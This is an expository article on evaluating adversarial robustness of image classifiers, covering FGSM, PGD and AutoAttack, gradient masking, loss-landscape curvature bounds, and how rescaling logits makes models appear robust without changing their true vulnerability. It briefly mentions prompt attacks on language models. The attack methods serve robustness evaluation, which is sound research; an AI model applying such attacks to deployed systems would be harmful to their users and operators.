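# Evaluating adversarial robustness with loss-landscape geometry as well as attack success rates

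## What attack success rates measure and what a loss landscape is

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct outputs when someone alters its inputs to cause errors. Researchers have studied it most in image classification. A network that labels photographs well will often mislabel them after a change too small for a person to notice. The altered image is called an adversarial example. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) write in their review, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, that such a change exists for virtually any image that a standard network classifies correctly.

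Researchers usually measure robustness by attacking the model and counting how often it fails. Some also examine the model's loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse and that training is meant to reduce. They study how steeply the loss rises around an image, how sharply it curves, and how it changes between one low point and another. They hope this shape, called the loss landscape, provides information that the failure count doesn't.

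### Threat models and attacks

An attack success rate means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker may do and what the attacker knows. For images, the most common threat model lets the attacker change every pixel value by at most a fixed amount ε, which is called an ℓ∞ bound. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, the standard choice is ε = 8/255, or eight steps on the usual 0-to-255 scale of colour values. Most robustness evaluations assume a white-box attacker. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines this as an attacker who knows the network's architecture, its weights and the details of its defence, but not the random numbers it draws at test time.

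Write θ for the model's weights, x for an image, y for its correct label and L(θ, x, y) for the loss. The usual loss is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. If S is the set of allowed changes, the attacker's problem in the formulation of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, is

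max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y).

For neural networks, this problem has many separate local maxima, and reaching one does not show that it is the highest. Attacks differ in how they search for a maximum.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced, takes one step:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

The gradient ∇ₓL gives how fast the loss changes with each pixel. FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient and moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. If the loss were a linear function of the image, no allowed change would raise it more. The rise would be ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries, which can be large even when every entry is small. For example, a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. If pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1 and every gradient entry has size 0.01, changing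 one value by 8/255 would add about 0.0003 to the loss, while changing all of them by that amount would add about 0.96.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats smaller steps of size α and corrects each one:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y))).

Here Π returns the image to the nearest point the threat model allows, which under an ℓ∞ bound means clipping each pixel. Evaluators usually run PGD several times from random allowed points and keep the worst result for each image.

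Mądry and colleagues used PGD both to attack networks and to train them on attacked images with their correct labels, a method called adversarial training. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty steps. The last three figures are values of robust accuracy, the share of test images still classified correctly under attack, for the same network and threat model. Attack success rates express the same information, but they depend on which images are counted. The twenty-step attack leaves 54.2% of all images misclassified, but it succeeds on only about 47.5% of the images that the network classified correctly before the attack.

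Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many of PGD's failures to two settings, the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. Their replacement, Auto-PGD, starts with a step size of 2ε and halves it when too few steps raise the loss, restarting each time from the best point so far. Cross-entropy can fail when the logits, the scores a classifier computes for each class, are large. The classifier picks the class with the highest logit, so multiplying all the logits by a large constant changes no decision. But it pushes p so close to 1 that the gradient rounds to zero, and an attack that follows the gradient stops moving. For one CIFAR-10 model, Auto-PGD on cross-entropy left robust accuracy at 79.67%, and adding other attacks lowered it to 40.22%. Croce and Hein therefore also use a loss based on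 a ratio of differences between logits, which rescaling doesn't change.

AutoAttack is their fixed ensemble of four attacks:

- Auto-PGD on cross-entropy;
- Auto-PGD on the logit ratio, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes;
- FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest change that alters the decision;
- Square Attack, a random search with 5,000 queries and no gradients.

An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. For all but one of 49 published models without random components, the ensemble gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 of them the drop exceeded ten percentage points. Croce and Hein proposed the ensemble as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim that it was the strongest possible attack. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) report in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual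 Attacks* that running it often takes longer than training the model did. They built a stronger single attack, largely by changing the loss again, to the gap between the probabilities of the most probable wrong class and the correct one.

No fixed ensemble of attacks can cover every defence, so careful evaluators also write adaptive attacks, designed for the model under test. For example, if a defence passes the image through a filter with no usable derivative, Athalye and colleagues run the filter as normal to compute the model's output, but compute the gradient as if the filter left the image unchanged.

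### What a failed attack leaves open

A model's true robust accuracy is the share of test inputs on which every allowed change leaves the answer correct. An attack tries some of those changes and returns one of them, δ_A. By the definition of a maximum,

L(θ, x + δ_A, y) ≤ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y).

The attack's result is a lower bound on the worst loss, so the measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. One adversarial example proves that the model is not robust at that input, since anyone can run the model on it and check, whereas a failed attack shows only that the search did not find one. Athalye and colleagues describe the same asymmetry between attacker and defender, where the attacker needs one method that works and the defender has to show that none does.

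Mathematical proofs can give a lower bound on a model's robustness. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, lists one small CIFAR-10 network with a provable robust accuracy of 32.24%. Its measured accuracy under attack, which is an upper bound, is 32.64%, so the two bounds are less than half a percentage point apart. But that network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly, and the strongest entries on the list have only the upper bound.

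A small example shows how much a single attack can miss. Suppose the input is one number, the attacker can add any δ between −1 and 1, and there are two classes, so the model errs exactly when its cross-entropy loss exceeds log 2, about 0.69. Model A has loss 0.3 + 0.2δ. Model B has the same loss except between δ = −0.9 and δ = −0.7, where the loss rises to 2 and falls back. On both models, PGD from δ = 0 follows the same upward slope to δ = 1, where it stops at a loss of 0.5. If every test input behaves like this one, both models have a robust accuracy of 100% under this attack, which is correct for model A, but model B's true robust accuracy is 0%. A fine scan of δ would reveal model B's errors in this one-dimensional example, but trying just two values of each colour entry in a CIFAR-10 image would take 2 to the power 3,072 evaluations.

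Model B is a case of gradient masking, meaning that adversarial examples exist but the model's gradients do not lead to them. In model B, the loss near the input rises gently in the direction away from a much steeper increase, so following the gradient leads an attack the wrong way. In other cases, the loss is flat around the input before it rises sharply, so the gradient is zero and a gradient attack never leaves its starting point. Designers can cause gradient masking deliberately or by accident, for instance by using operations that have no derivative or by making random changes to the input. The adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker may still find them by searching without gradients or by using another model's gradients.

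Published models behave similarly. Croce and Hein report that under Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, a CIFAR-10 model by Rice and colleagues had 57.00% accuracy and one by Pang and colleagues had 57.07%. Under all of AutoAttack, the accuracies were 53.42% and 43.48%. These are still upper bounds on robust accuracy, so they do not strictly prove that the first model is more robust, but they reveal a gap of about ten points that did not appear under the single attack.

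The same problem affects the top of the RobustBench leaderboard. RobustBench runs AutoAttack on every entry, accepts adaptive evaluations from outsiders, and ranks models by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found. The leading CIFAR-10 entry is a large network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained with 300 million synthetic images. The second entry is the same network with an added operation, MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in the network's internal features. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, a network by Wang and colleagues ranks first and its MeanSparse version ranks second.

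| Dataset (ε = 8/255) | Model | Under AutoAttack | Lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | the same with MeanSparse | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-100 | Wang and colleagues | 42.67% | 42.66% |
| CIFAR-100 | the same with MeanSparse | 44.78% | 42.25% |

Under AutoAttack alone, MeanSparse shows a gain of about two points on each dataset. When evaluators adapted the gradient computation to the operation MeanSparse adds, the gain became a small loss. In mid-2026, the Bartoldson network was in first place on CIFAR-10 (*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, June 2026), and the newest model on the leaderboard dated from 2024 (Bunzel, *VanillaBench*, July 2026). For ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs in a thousand classes, Bunzel gives a top robust accuracy of 62.12% at the smaller bound of 4/255. That model also uses MeanSparse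 and was tested with AutoAttack alone, so the figure may well be too high.

### Two landscapes and their measurements

A loss landscape is the loss as a function of one set of variables, with everything else held fixed. Two sets of variables can play this role, giving two kinds of landscape, and writers often treat claims about one as claims about the other.

The input-space landscape holds the weights θ fixed and varies the image. Each image has its own, with 3,072 dimensions on CIFAR-10, and attacks climb on it. The weight-space landscape holds the data fixed and varies θ. It has one dimension for every weight, which means tens of millions for a typical large image network, and ordinary training descends on it. Adversarial training joins the two. Mądry and colleagues choose θ to minimise

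ρ(θ) = average over (x, y) of [max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)].

This robust loss is a function of the weights, so it has its own weight-space landscape, but finding the height at each point requires a search in input space. In practice, an attack performs this search and only estimates the height, so a weak attack makes the whole surface look lower than it is.

The same vocabulary serves for both landscapes. Let u stand for whichever quantity varies.

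- The **gradient** g = ∇L(u) is the list of first derivatives. It points in the direction of steepest rise.
- The **Hessian** H is the matrix of second derivatives, Hᵢⱼ = ∂²L/∂uᵢ∂uⱼ. It measures curvature, or how fast the gradient changes. For a small step v, L(u + v) ≈ L(u) + g·v + ½ vᵀHv.
- The **largest eigenvalue** λ_max is the greatest value of vᵀHv over all steps v of length 1. It is the curvature in the direction that bends upward most.
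- **Sharpness** is high sensitivity of the loss to small changes in u, and **flatness** is low sensitivity. Some authors use λ_max as the measure. Others use the worst rise within a radius r, max over ‖v‖ ≤ r of L(u + v) − L(u).
- A **barrier** is the rise along a path above the average loss of its two ends. For a path γ(t) with t running from 0 to 1, it is max over t of L(γ(t)) − ½(L(γ(0)) + L(γ(1))). If the ends have losses of 0.2 and 0.4 and the path peaks at 1.5, the barrier is 1.2.

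Separately trained models show **mode connectivity** when a path of low loss connects them. Attacks raise the loss that training lowers, so the obstacles in input space are often dips in the loss rather than barriers. Mądry and colleagues found many separate maxima around a single image, with a dip along the straight line between any two of them.

Flatness in weight space does not imply flatness in input space, or vice versa. For example, suppose a model with one weight w and one input x classifies by the sign of wx, and the correct answer is positive. With the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−wx)), the curvature in the input is w² times a factor that depends only on wx, and the curvature in the weight is x² times the same factor. If w = 10 and x = 0.1, the input curvature is about 20, the weight curvature is about 0.002, and a change of 0.1 in the input is enough to reach the decision boundary.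 If w = 0.1 and x = 10, the input curvature is about 0.002, the weight curvature is about 20, and reaching the boundary takes a change of 10. The model that is flatter in weight space is therefore easier to fool in this example, so any general link between weight-space flatness and robustness needs further assumptions about the network, the data or the training.

In input space, what flatness shows about robustness depends on how it is measured. One measure is the largest rise in loss within a radius, taken over exactly the changes that the threat model allows. This is the attacker's own problem with a constant subtracted, so solving it would settle whether the model is robust, but it is just as hard to compute. The gradient and Hessian at the clean image take much less computation, but they describe only the immediate neighbourhood. Models A and B above have the same gradient, 0.2, and the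 same second derivative, zero, at δ = 0, so no derivative taken there can distinguish them. Zero curvature also does not guarantee safety, since a linear loss has zero curvature and can still rise steeply. Multiplying the logits by a constant changes the gradient and curvature of the loss but leaves every decision, and therefore the true robustness, unchanged.

Plots of loss landscapes also need careful reading, because each can show only two directions out of thousands. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues plot several slices through one network around the same image, and the decision boundary looks flat, strongly curved or far away depending on the directions chosen. The boundary is usually far from the image along random directions, even when an adversarial example lies close by in another direction.

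### Three uses for landscape measures

Researchers have proposed landscape measures to rank models, explain why some are more robust than others, and check whether an attack worked. The measure must meet different requirements for each use.

To rank models, a measure has to track true robustness from one network to the next. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, tested measures taken along the path of a PGD attack, using a small network and Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of grey-scale clothing images. One copy of the network was trained against changes of up to 0.1 and another against changes of up to 0.2. Their average loss curves under attack were similar, with final values only 0.052 apart, yet at a bound of 0.2 their robust accuracies were 8.35% and 68.24%. Durgule concludes that such curves do not reliably separate strong models from weak ones. The comparison is weaker evidence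 than it looks, because the curves come from attacks at 0.1, where the models' robust accuracies were also similar, at 73.0% and 75.3%. The paper's measurement of how closely successive gradients agree in direction, where 1 means identical directions, supports the conclusion better. Early in the attack, this agreement averaged 0.758 for one model and 0.198 for the other, although their robust accuracies at 0.1 were almost equal. These results are a reason for caution, but they come from one architecture on one easy dataset and do not settle the question for larger models.

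An explanation has to identify a feature of the landscape that produces robustness or the lack of it. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* gave an early explanation that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions, so many tiny changes to the input add up. As evidence, it cited the single FGSM step, which made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images with an average confidence of 97.6%. Explanations based on the landscape can be circular. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss maxima around an image are much lower in adversarially trained networks than in ordinary ones, but adversarial training works by lowering those maxima. A landscape feature explains more if it can be measured without running the attack and if deliberately changing it changes robustness.

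Checking an attack is the most modest of the three uses, since the measure need only indicate whether the search on one model went well. In an early check of this sort, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points for each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that PGD was finding maxima about as high as any gradient method would find, though they granted that isolated higher ones might exist. Results from later attacks mostly supported them. AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network from the same work to 44.04%, less than two points below the original 45.8%. On their network for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Croce and Hein lowered robust accuracy to 90.57% with Auto-PGD and to 88.56% with Square Attack, which uses no gradients. Gradient searches that agree with one another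 can therefore still miss the same adversarial examples, though here the difference was only about two points.

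## Mathematical arguments linking flatness to robustness

The gradient and curvature of the loss at an image give a rough prediction of how much an attacker must change the image before the model's label changes. Most mathematical arguments for a link between flatness and robustness build on this prediction. Some consider the loss only as a function of the input, while others are attempts to derive flatness in the input from flatness in the weights.

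### Curvature and the distance to an error

Suppose that a model labels an image correctly and that the label changes once the loss has risen by c. An attacker moves a distance r along the gradient, which has length g, and the loss has curvature k in that direction. To second order, the loss rises by gr + ½kr². Setting this equal to c and solving for r gives

r = (−g + √(g² + 2kc)) / k,

or simply c/g when k = 0.

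An attacker might need to raise the loss by c = 1.5 to change the label. A rise of this size is possible with ten classes, because a model can keep the right label until its loss reaches log 10, about 2.3. If the gradient is g = 1 and the loss is linear, the attacker has to move the image by 1.5. Adding curvature of k = 4 reduces that distance to about 0.65, although the loss and gradient at the image are unchanged. If g = 0.01 and k = 100, the gradient alone gives a distance of 150, but the formula gives about 0.17, with curvature supplying all but 0.002 of the rise. A small gradient at the image is therefore poor evidence of robustness.

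Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, turned this calculation into bounds on r*, the length of the smallest change that fools the model. Let λ be the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian at the image, and let g_e be the size of the gradient's component along the matching direction, where the loss curves upward most. Then

(−g + √(g² + 2λc)) / λ ≤ r* ≤ (−g_e + √(g_e² + 2λc)) / λ.

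The lower bound holds because no step of length r can raise a quadratic loss by more than gr + ½λr². The upper bound holds because the attacker can always step along the direction of greatest curvature, choosing the sign for which the gradient does not lower the loss. The two bounds are equal when the gradient points along that direction. On CIFAR-10, the average alignment between the gradient and the direction of greatest curvature, where 1 means identical, was 0.43 for an ordinary network and 0.90 after further training on adversarial examples. Two random directions would have an alignment of about 0.02. With g = 1, λ = 4 and c = 1.5, an alignment of 0.43 puts r* between 0.65 and 0.77, and an alignment of 0.90 puts it between 0.65 and 0.67.

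Both bounds fall as λ rises, if the gradient and c stay fixed. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conclude that a nearly linear loss is good for robustness. This is compatible with the older explanation that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, since a straight loss with a steep gradient still reaches c within a short distance. For a given gradient and c, adding upward curvature can only shorten that distance. Training changes the curvature, the gradient and c at once, so the theorem alone cannot show that lowering curvature makes a network more robust. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested this by training networks with a penalty on curvature.

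The theorem assumes two classes, a nonnegative largest eigenvalue, and straight-line (ℓ2) distance. Converting to the more common ℓ∞ bound weakens the guarantee considerably. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and changing each by ε produces an ℓ2 distance of about 55ε, so a guaranteed ℓ2 distance of 0.65 becomes an ℓ∞ distance of only about 3/255.

The most demanding assumption is that the loss stays quadratic all the way to the error. Model B from the previous section violates this assumption. With its gradient of 0.2 and curvature of zero, the quadratic approximation gives a distance of almost 2 units to the nearest error, which is outside the allowed range, but there are errors less than 0.9 away. Many real networks use ReLU units, which output the larger of zero and their input. The logits of such a network are piecewise linear in the image, so their second derivatives are zero almost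 everywhere, even if the slope changes sharply a short distance away. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore estimate curvature from the change in the gradient over a finite step. This captures more of the neighbourhood, but only along the directions they try.

A proof of robustness needs a limit on the curvature everywhere an attacker could move the input. *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (Singla and Feizi, 2020) uses a network's weights to derive such limits for the gap between the correct class's logit and a wrong class's logit. If the gap never curves downward faster than M, then over a distance r it can shrink by at most gr + ½Mr², where g is now the length of the gap's gradient. The formula for r, with M in place of k and the starting gap in place of c, then gives a distance within which the label provably cannot change to that class. Singla and Feizi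 obtain a distance at least this large by solving a convex optimisation problem.

They trained small networks on MNIST to keep M low, and report provable robust accuracies of 69.79%, 57.78% and 53.19% for two, three and four layers. An earlier method based on interval bounds reached about 45% in each case. Without such training, the computed limit on curvature can be far above the true curvature, especially in deep networks, and the guaranteed distance shrinks to almost zero. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) computes the limit layer by layer. If no layer can stretch distances, the limit for the whole network is the sum of the limits for its layers.

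### From flat weights to stable inputs

Most research on flatness concerns weight space, where flat minima have a long-standing association with good performance on new data. To connect that kind of flatness to attacks, it helps to split a network into two parts. A feature extractor turns the image x into a list of m numbers, φ(x), and a last layer with weight matrix W turns those features into logits, Wφ(x). Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, start from an identity that holds for any matrix A:

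W(φ + Aφ) = (W + WA)φ.

Changing the features φ by Aφ has the same effect on the logits as changing the weights W by WA. So if small changes in W barely change the loss at an image, the corresponding changes in the features barely change it either.

Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, apply this identity to attacks. They use a measure called relative sharpness, κ, which is the squared length of W times the trace of the Hessian with respect to W (the sum of its eigenvalues). For cross-entropy and a single image, they show that it equals

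κ = ‖W‖² · Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) · Σᵢ φᵢ²,

where pⱼ is the probability that the model gives to class j. The outer factors are the squared size of the weights and the squared size of the features.

The middle factor depends only on the model's confidence. With ten classes, it is 0.9 when the model spreads its probability evenly and 0.5 when it splits the probability between two classes. At 99% confidence in one class it is about 0.02, and at 99.99% about 0.0002. The formula does not include the correct label, so a confident error and an equally confident correct answer count as equally flat.

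Multiplying by ‖W‖² makes the measure respond to relative changes. In the one-weight example from the previous section, the two models' weight curvatures differ by a factor of 10,000, but both have a relative sharpness of about 0.2, because in both cases the input must change by 100% to reach the decision boundary. In absolute terms, that is a change of 0.1 for one model and 10 for the other. A bound on absolute changes to the image therefore has to take in the size of the features and how quickly they change. Walter and colleagues derive one in three steps:

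1. Suppose that moving the image by a distance d moves the features by at most Kd (K is a Lipschitz constant of the feature extractor), and that the feature vector has length at least b. The features then change by a fraction Δ of at most Kd/b.
2. By the identity, this has the same effect as changing the last layer's weights by a fraction of at most Δ.
3. A Taylor expansion of the loss in W bounds the effect of that weight change. At a minimum the first-order term vanishes. The second-order term is at most ½Δ²κ, and a limit on the third derivatives controls the rest.

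With n classes and m features, and images scaled to length at most 1, the result is

rise in loss ≤ K²κd² / (2b²) + nmK⁶d³ / (24b³).

Now fix a tolerated rise τ and ask how large d can be. When κ is large, the first term dominates and the guaranteed distance is about (b/K)·√(2τ/κ), so flatter models get a larger guarantee. (The paper prints a cube-root rate here, but solving its own bound gives a square root.) As κ goes to zero the first term disappears, but the second does not depend on κ, and the distance levels off at

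d = (b/K²) · (24τ/(nm))^(1/3).

Flatness at one point limits the curvature of the loss there, but not how quickly that curvature can change nearby. Beyond a certain distance, only the smoothness of the feature extractor can keep the loss low. For ten classes, 512 features and a tolerated rise in loss of log 2, that distance is about 0.15·b/K². If b = 1 and K = 10, it is 0.0015, far too small to cover the usual attacks. Walter and colleagues do not offer the bound as a practical guarantee.

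The derivation also treats the first-order term as zero. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient is zero only when the model gives the correct label probability 1, which is impossible with finite weights. The bound is therefore a reasonable approximation only for images that the model classifies correctly and confidently.

Walter and colleagues justify their focus on the last layer by tracing curvature backwards through the network. In a ReLU network, everything before the softmax (the step that turns logits into probabilities) is piecewise linear, so within each linear piece all the curvature of the loss comes from the output. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the image, the input-space Hessian is

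Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J.

When the model is almost certain of one class, the middle matrix is close to zero, so the curvature shrinks in every earlier layer and in the input. The earlier layers can still magnify the remaining curvature. In a test on a wide residual network, relative sharpness during an attack rose and fell in the same pattern in the last five layers, but it increased from tens in the last layer to around a thousand in the earliest of the five.

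Walter and colleagues note that this step of the argument does not hold for transformers. Attention multiplies quantities that each depend on the input, so a transformer's logits are curved functions of the input. A flat output layer therefore does not make the whole network flat. The closed form for κ in the last layer still applies.

### Rescaling a model without changing its decisions

Sharpness depends on confidence, so multiplying a classifier's logits by a constant can make it flatter. Suppose a linear model with two classes has a margin of 2 at one image, where the margin is the correct logit minus the wrong one. A perturbation allowed by the threat model lowers the margin to −1 and flips the label. Multiplying the logits by s changes these margins to 2s and −s, so the same perturbation flips the label for every positive s. The loss is log(1 + exp(−s × margin)), with the margin measured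 before scaling, and its slope with respect to that margin has size s/(1 + exp(2s)) at the original image.

| Scale s | Loss at margin 2 | Loss at margin 0.5 | Loss at margin 0 | Loss at margin −1 | Slope at margin 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 1.31 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.007 | 0.69 | 10.0 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 50 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.69 | 50.0 | 2 × 10⁻⁴² |

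At s = 10, the loss is almost perfectly flat from the image until the perturbation nearly reaches the decision boundary, and then it rises steeply. The distance to the boundary is 2 in units of margin at every scale. The second-order formula, applied to the loss, gives a distance of 2.3 at s = 1 and about 2,600 at s = 10. Applied to the difference between the logits, as in Singla and Feizi's certificates, it gives exactly 2 at both scales, because scaling multiplies g, k and c by the same factor.

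The same model shows that the guaranteed radius of Walter and colleagues does not hold as printed when the weights grow. Let the single feature be the input itself, with x = 1 and logits sx and −sx, so the perturbation above moves x to −0.5. At s = 10 this raises the loss by 10, but the printed bound allows a rise of only 0.28. The bound fails because a weight change of relative size Δ has length Δ‖W‖, so the cubic term should include a factor of ‖W‖³, which the paper omits. With that factor restored, the guaranteed distance levels off only if the size of the weights stays fixed. Flattening the model by scaling up its weights eventually shrinks the guaranteed distance.

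Scaling is still a clean way to vary sharpness in an experiment because it needs no retraining. Walter and colleagues trained four kinds of convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and multiplied the last layer's weights by factors from 0.25 to 50. They then tracked the loss during a deliberately weak attack of 25 steps that changed each image by at most 0.025 in ℓ2 norm. In their main example, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the unscaled network still classified 90.33% of test images correctly under this attack.

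The loss rose less in flatter networks. For one image, the loss at s = 0.5 climbed steadily from the first step, while at s = 50 it stayed almost constant over most of the path and then rose abruptly. Walter and colleagues call the flat stretch a basin. Its width varied from image to image, and CIFAR-10 images with lower initial sharpness tended to have wider basins. The correlation was weaker on CIFAR-100.

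These results agree with the two-class example, which also shows that they imply little about robustness. Scaling up lowers the loss on the correct side of the boundary and raises it on the wrong side. Most images never crossed the boundary under such a weak attack, so their losses shrank even though the boundary did not move. The correlation between basin width and sharpness is more informative because it compares images within one network, where less confident predictions may well lie closer to an error.

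In a comparison between networks, however, the more robust one was slightly sharper, as measured by the trace of its Hessian. Walter and colleagues repeated the test on an adversarially trained ResNet-18, using an attack with twenty times the radius, and found much wider basins. But the trace was about 1.0, compared with 0.6 for the ordinary network. They attribute the greater sharpness to the robust network's lower confidence.

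Their most direct evidence on attack success rates comes from a standard ten-step PGD attack with an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255. As they raised s from 1 to 100, the measured robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 rose from 0% to 93%, the same as its accuracy on unaltered images. But every adversarial example found at s = 1 still fooled the scaled networks. Scaling had made the network much flatter and made it appear almost perfectly robust, without changing its real vulnerability.

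Walter and colleagues attribute the failed attacks to the flatness of the loss, but the immediate cause is probably gradients rounding to zero, as in the previous section. In exact arithmetic, a tiny gradient would be as useful to PGD as a large one, because PGD needs only the signs. At s = 50 in the two-class example, however, the slope is about 2 × 10⁻⁴², too small for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to store at full precision. Croce and Hein ran the reverse experiment on a published CIFAR-10 defence whose gradients were zero at almost every pixel. Dividing its logits by a constant was enough for PGD to work again and give a much more accurate estimate of robustness.

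Scaling can also mislead gradient-free attacks that use the model's probabilities to guide their search. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) attacked a text classifier by replacing words in film reviews. Scaling up the logits left accuracy on the original reviews at 89% but raised accuracy under attack from 20% to 59%. When nearly every probability is close to 1, the attack gets little indication of which replacement helps. The effect can also arise by accident, as Raina and colleagues found when they traced the apparent robustness of one form of adversarial training largely to a step that normalises gradients, which made the model extremely overconfident.

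### Flat regions beyond the decision boundary

The closed form for sharpness also predicts how sharpness changes during a successful attack. Near the boundary between two classes, the model gives each a probability of about one half, and the confidence factor is about 0.5. As the attack continues, the wrong class gains probability and the factor falls towards zero. Walter and colleagues observed this pattern along ten-step PGD paths with a bound of 8/255. Relative sharpness peaked near the decision boundary and then dropped almost to zero, while the loss kept increasing before levelling off at a high value. They call the flat region of confident errors the uncanny valley.

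The group first described this pattern in an earlier paper, *The Uncanny Valley* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2024). On CIFAR-10, sharpness peaked at around the third attack step for all four kinds of network. CIFAR-100 images already started in fairly sharp regions, which fits the lower accuracy on that dataset, but the attack again ended in a flat region. In networks trained against changes of 1/255 to 8/255, the peak came later as the training bound increased, and the more robust networks required stronger attacks, with bounds of up to 24/255, to reach the flat region. The pattern was less clear in three language models (Vicuna, Llama 2 and Guanaco), where attacks on the prompt rarely reached a truly flat region. The paper suggests that attacks on text, which can change only whole symbols, were too weak to reach one.

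These paths show that flatness alone is not a reliable sign that an answer is right, but it may still help separate attacked images from ordinary ones. In a preliminary test, Walter and colleagues used a single sharpness threshold to distinguish clean from adversarial CIFAR-10 images with about 92% accuracy. However, an attacker who knew about the threshold could try to stop where the sharpness looked normal, so the method may be less accurate against an adaptive attack.

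### Different weights for the same function

Another objection to weight-space flatness in general is that two networks can compute exactly the same function and have very different sharpness, as Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. A ReLU unit satisfies max(0, αz) = α·max(0, z) for any positive α, so multiplying one layer's weights by α and dividing the next layer's by α leaves every output unchanged. This rescaling does change the Hessian, dividing the first layer's block by α² and multiplying the second layer's by α². With α = 0.01, curvature in the first layer becomes 10,000 times as large.

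Dinh and colleagues can make the largest eigenvalue as large as they like by choosing α, at any minimum where the Hessian is not zero. They show that measuring the worst rise in loss within a fixed radius has the same problem. If α shrinks the first layer enough, a step within that radius can set all of that layer's weights to zero, so the network can no longer distinguish inputs. Measuring the volume of the low-loss region also fails, because every minimum of these networks has infinite volume.

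Dinh and colleagues were writing about performance on new data, but their argument applies unchanged to robustness. Adversarial examples depend only on the function that a network computes, so two copies that differ by such a rescaling have the same adversarial examples and the same true robust accuracy. Any measure that ranks one copy above the other reflects a difference that doesn't affect robustness. Sharpness and robustness may still be correlated among networks that people train in similar ways, since training may never produce the extreme copies. But sharpness in the raw weights cannot guarantee or cause robustness by itself.

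Relative sharpness partly resolves the objection. Multiplying all the features by α and dividing W by α leaves κ unchanged, because ‖W‖² and Σφᵢ² change by reciprocal factors. The full measure of Petzka and colleagues also stays the same when each feature has its own scaling factor, but the simplified version that Walter and colleagues compute does not. For example, if a single row of weights is (1, 1) and the features are (1, 1), the product of their squared lengths is 2 × 2 = 4. Multiplying the first feature by 10 and dividing its weight by 10 changes the product to 1.01 × 101, or about 102. The function and the confidence stay the same, but κ becomes about 25 times as large.

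Other researchers have tried to remove the problem by changing how flatness is measured. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (2023) considers changes of coordinates, which describe the same weights by different numbers. It shows that flatness stays the same if the rule for measuring distance between weight settings changes with the coordinates. This makes measurements consistent but leaves open which distance rule to start from. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) addresses the symmetries themselves by treating all weight settings related by rescaling or by reordering hidden units as a single point. It defines flatness on the resulting space and proves links from that flatness to smoothness in the input.

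A flatness measure that is invariant to reparameterisation may still fail to predict performance. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) evaluated several such measures on modern image and text models and found multiple cases where sharper minima did better on data that differed from the training data. The study tested natural shifts in the data, not attacks, but its results are a reason not to assume that invariant measures track performance.

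Dinh and colleagues extend their objection to input space, since preprocessing an image changes the gradient with respect to the processed values. If pixels run from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, the gradient shrinks by a factor of 255 and the curvature by a factor of about 65,000. In input space, however, the threat model's bound ε provides the missing reference. Both ε and the distance r in the second-order formula grow by a factor of 255, so their ratio does not change. Evaluators can therefore compare input-space measurements across models as long as they express them relative to ε.

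Unlike the rescaling of Dinh and colleagues, scaling the logits changes the model's probabilities and hence its loss. A measure can therefore be invariant to every reparameterisation of the weights and still fall towards zero when someone multiplies the logits by 100. Avoiding this requires a quantity based on the model's decision, such as the distance at which two logits become equal.

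## Controlled experiments on curvature and attack paths

The second-order bounds link curvature to robustness only if the gradient and the starting loss stay fixed, but training changes all three together. To test whether curvature matters in real networks, researchers have changed how networks are trained or built, then measured both the loss landscape in input space and the robust accuracy.

### Penalising curvature: CURE

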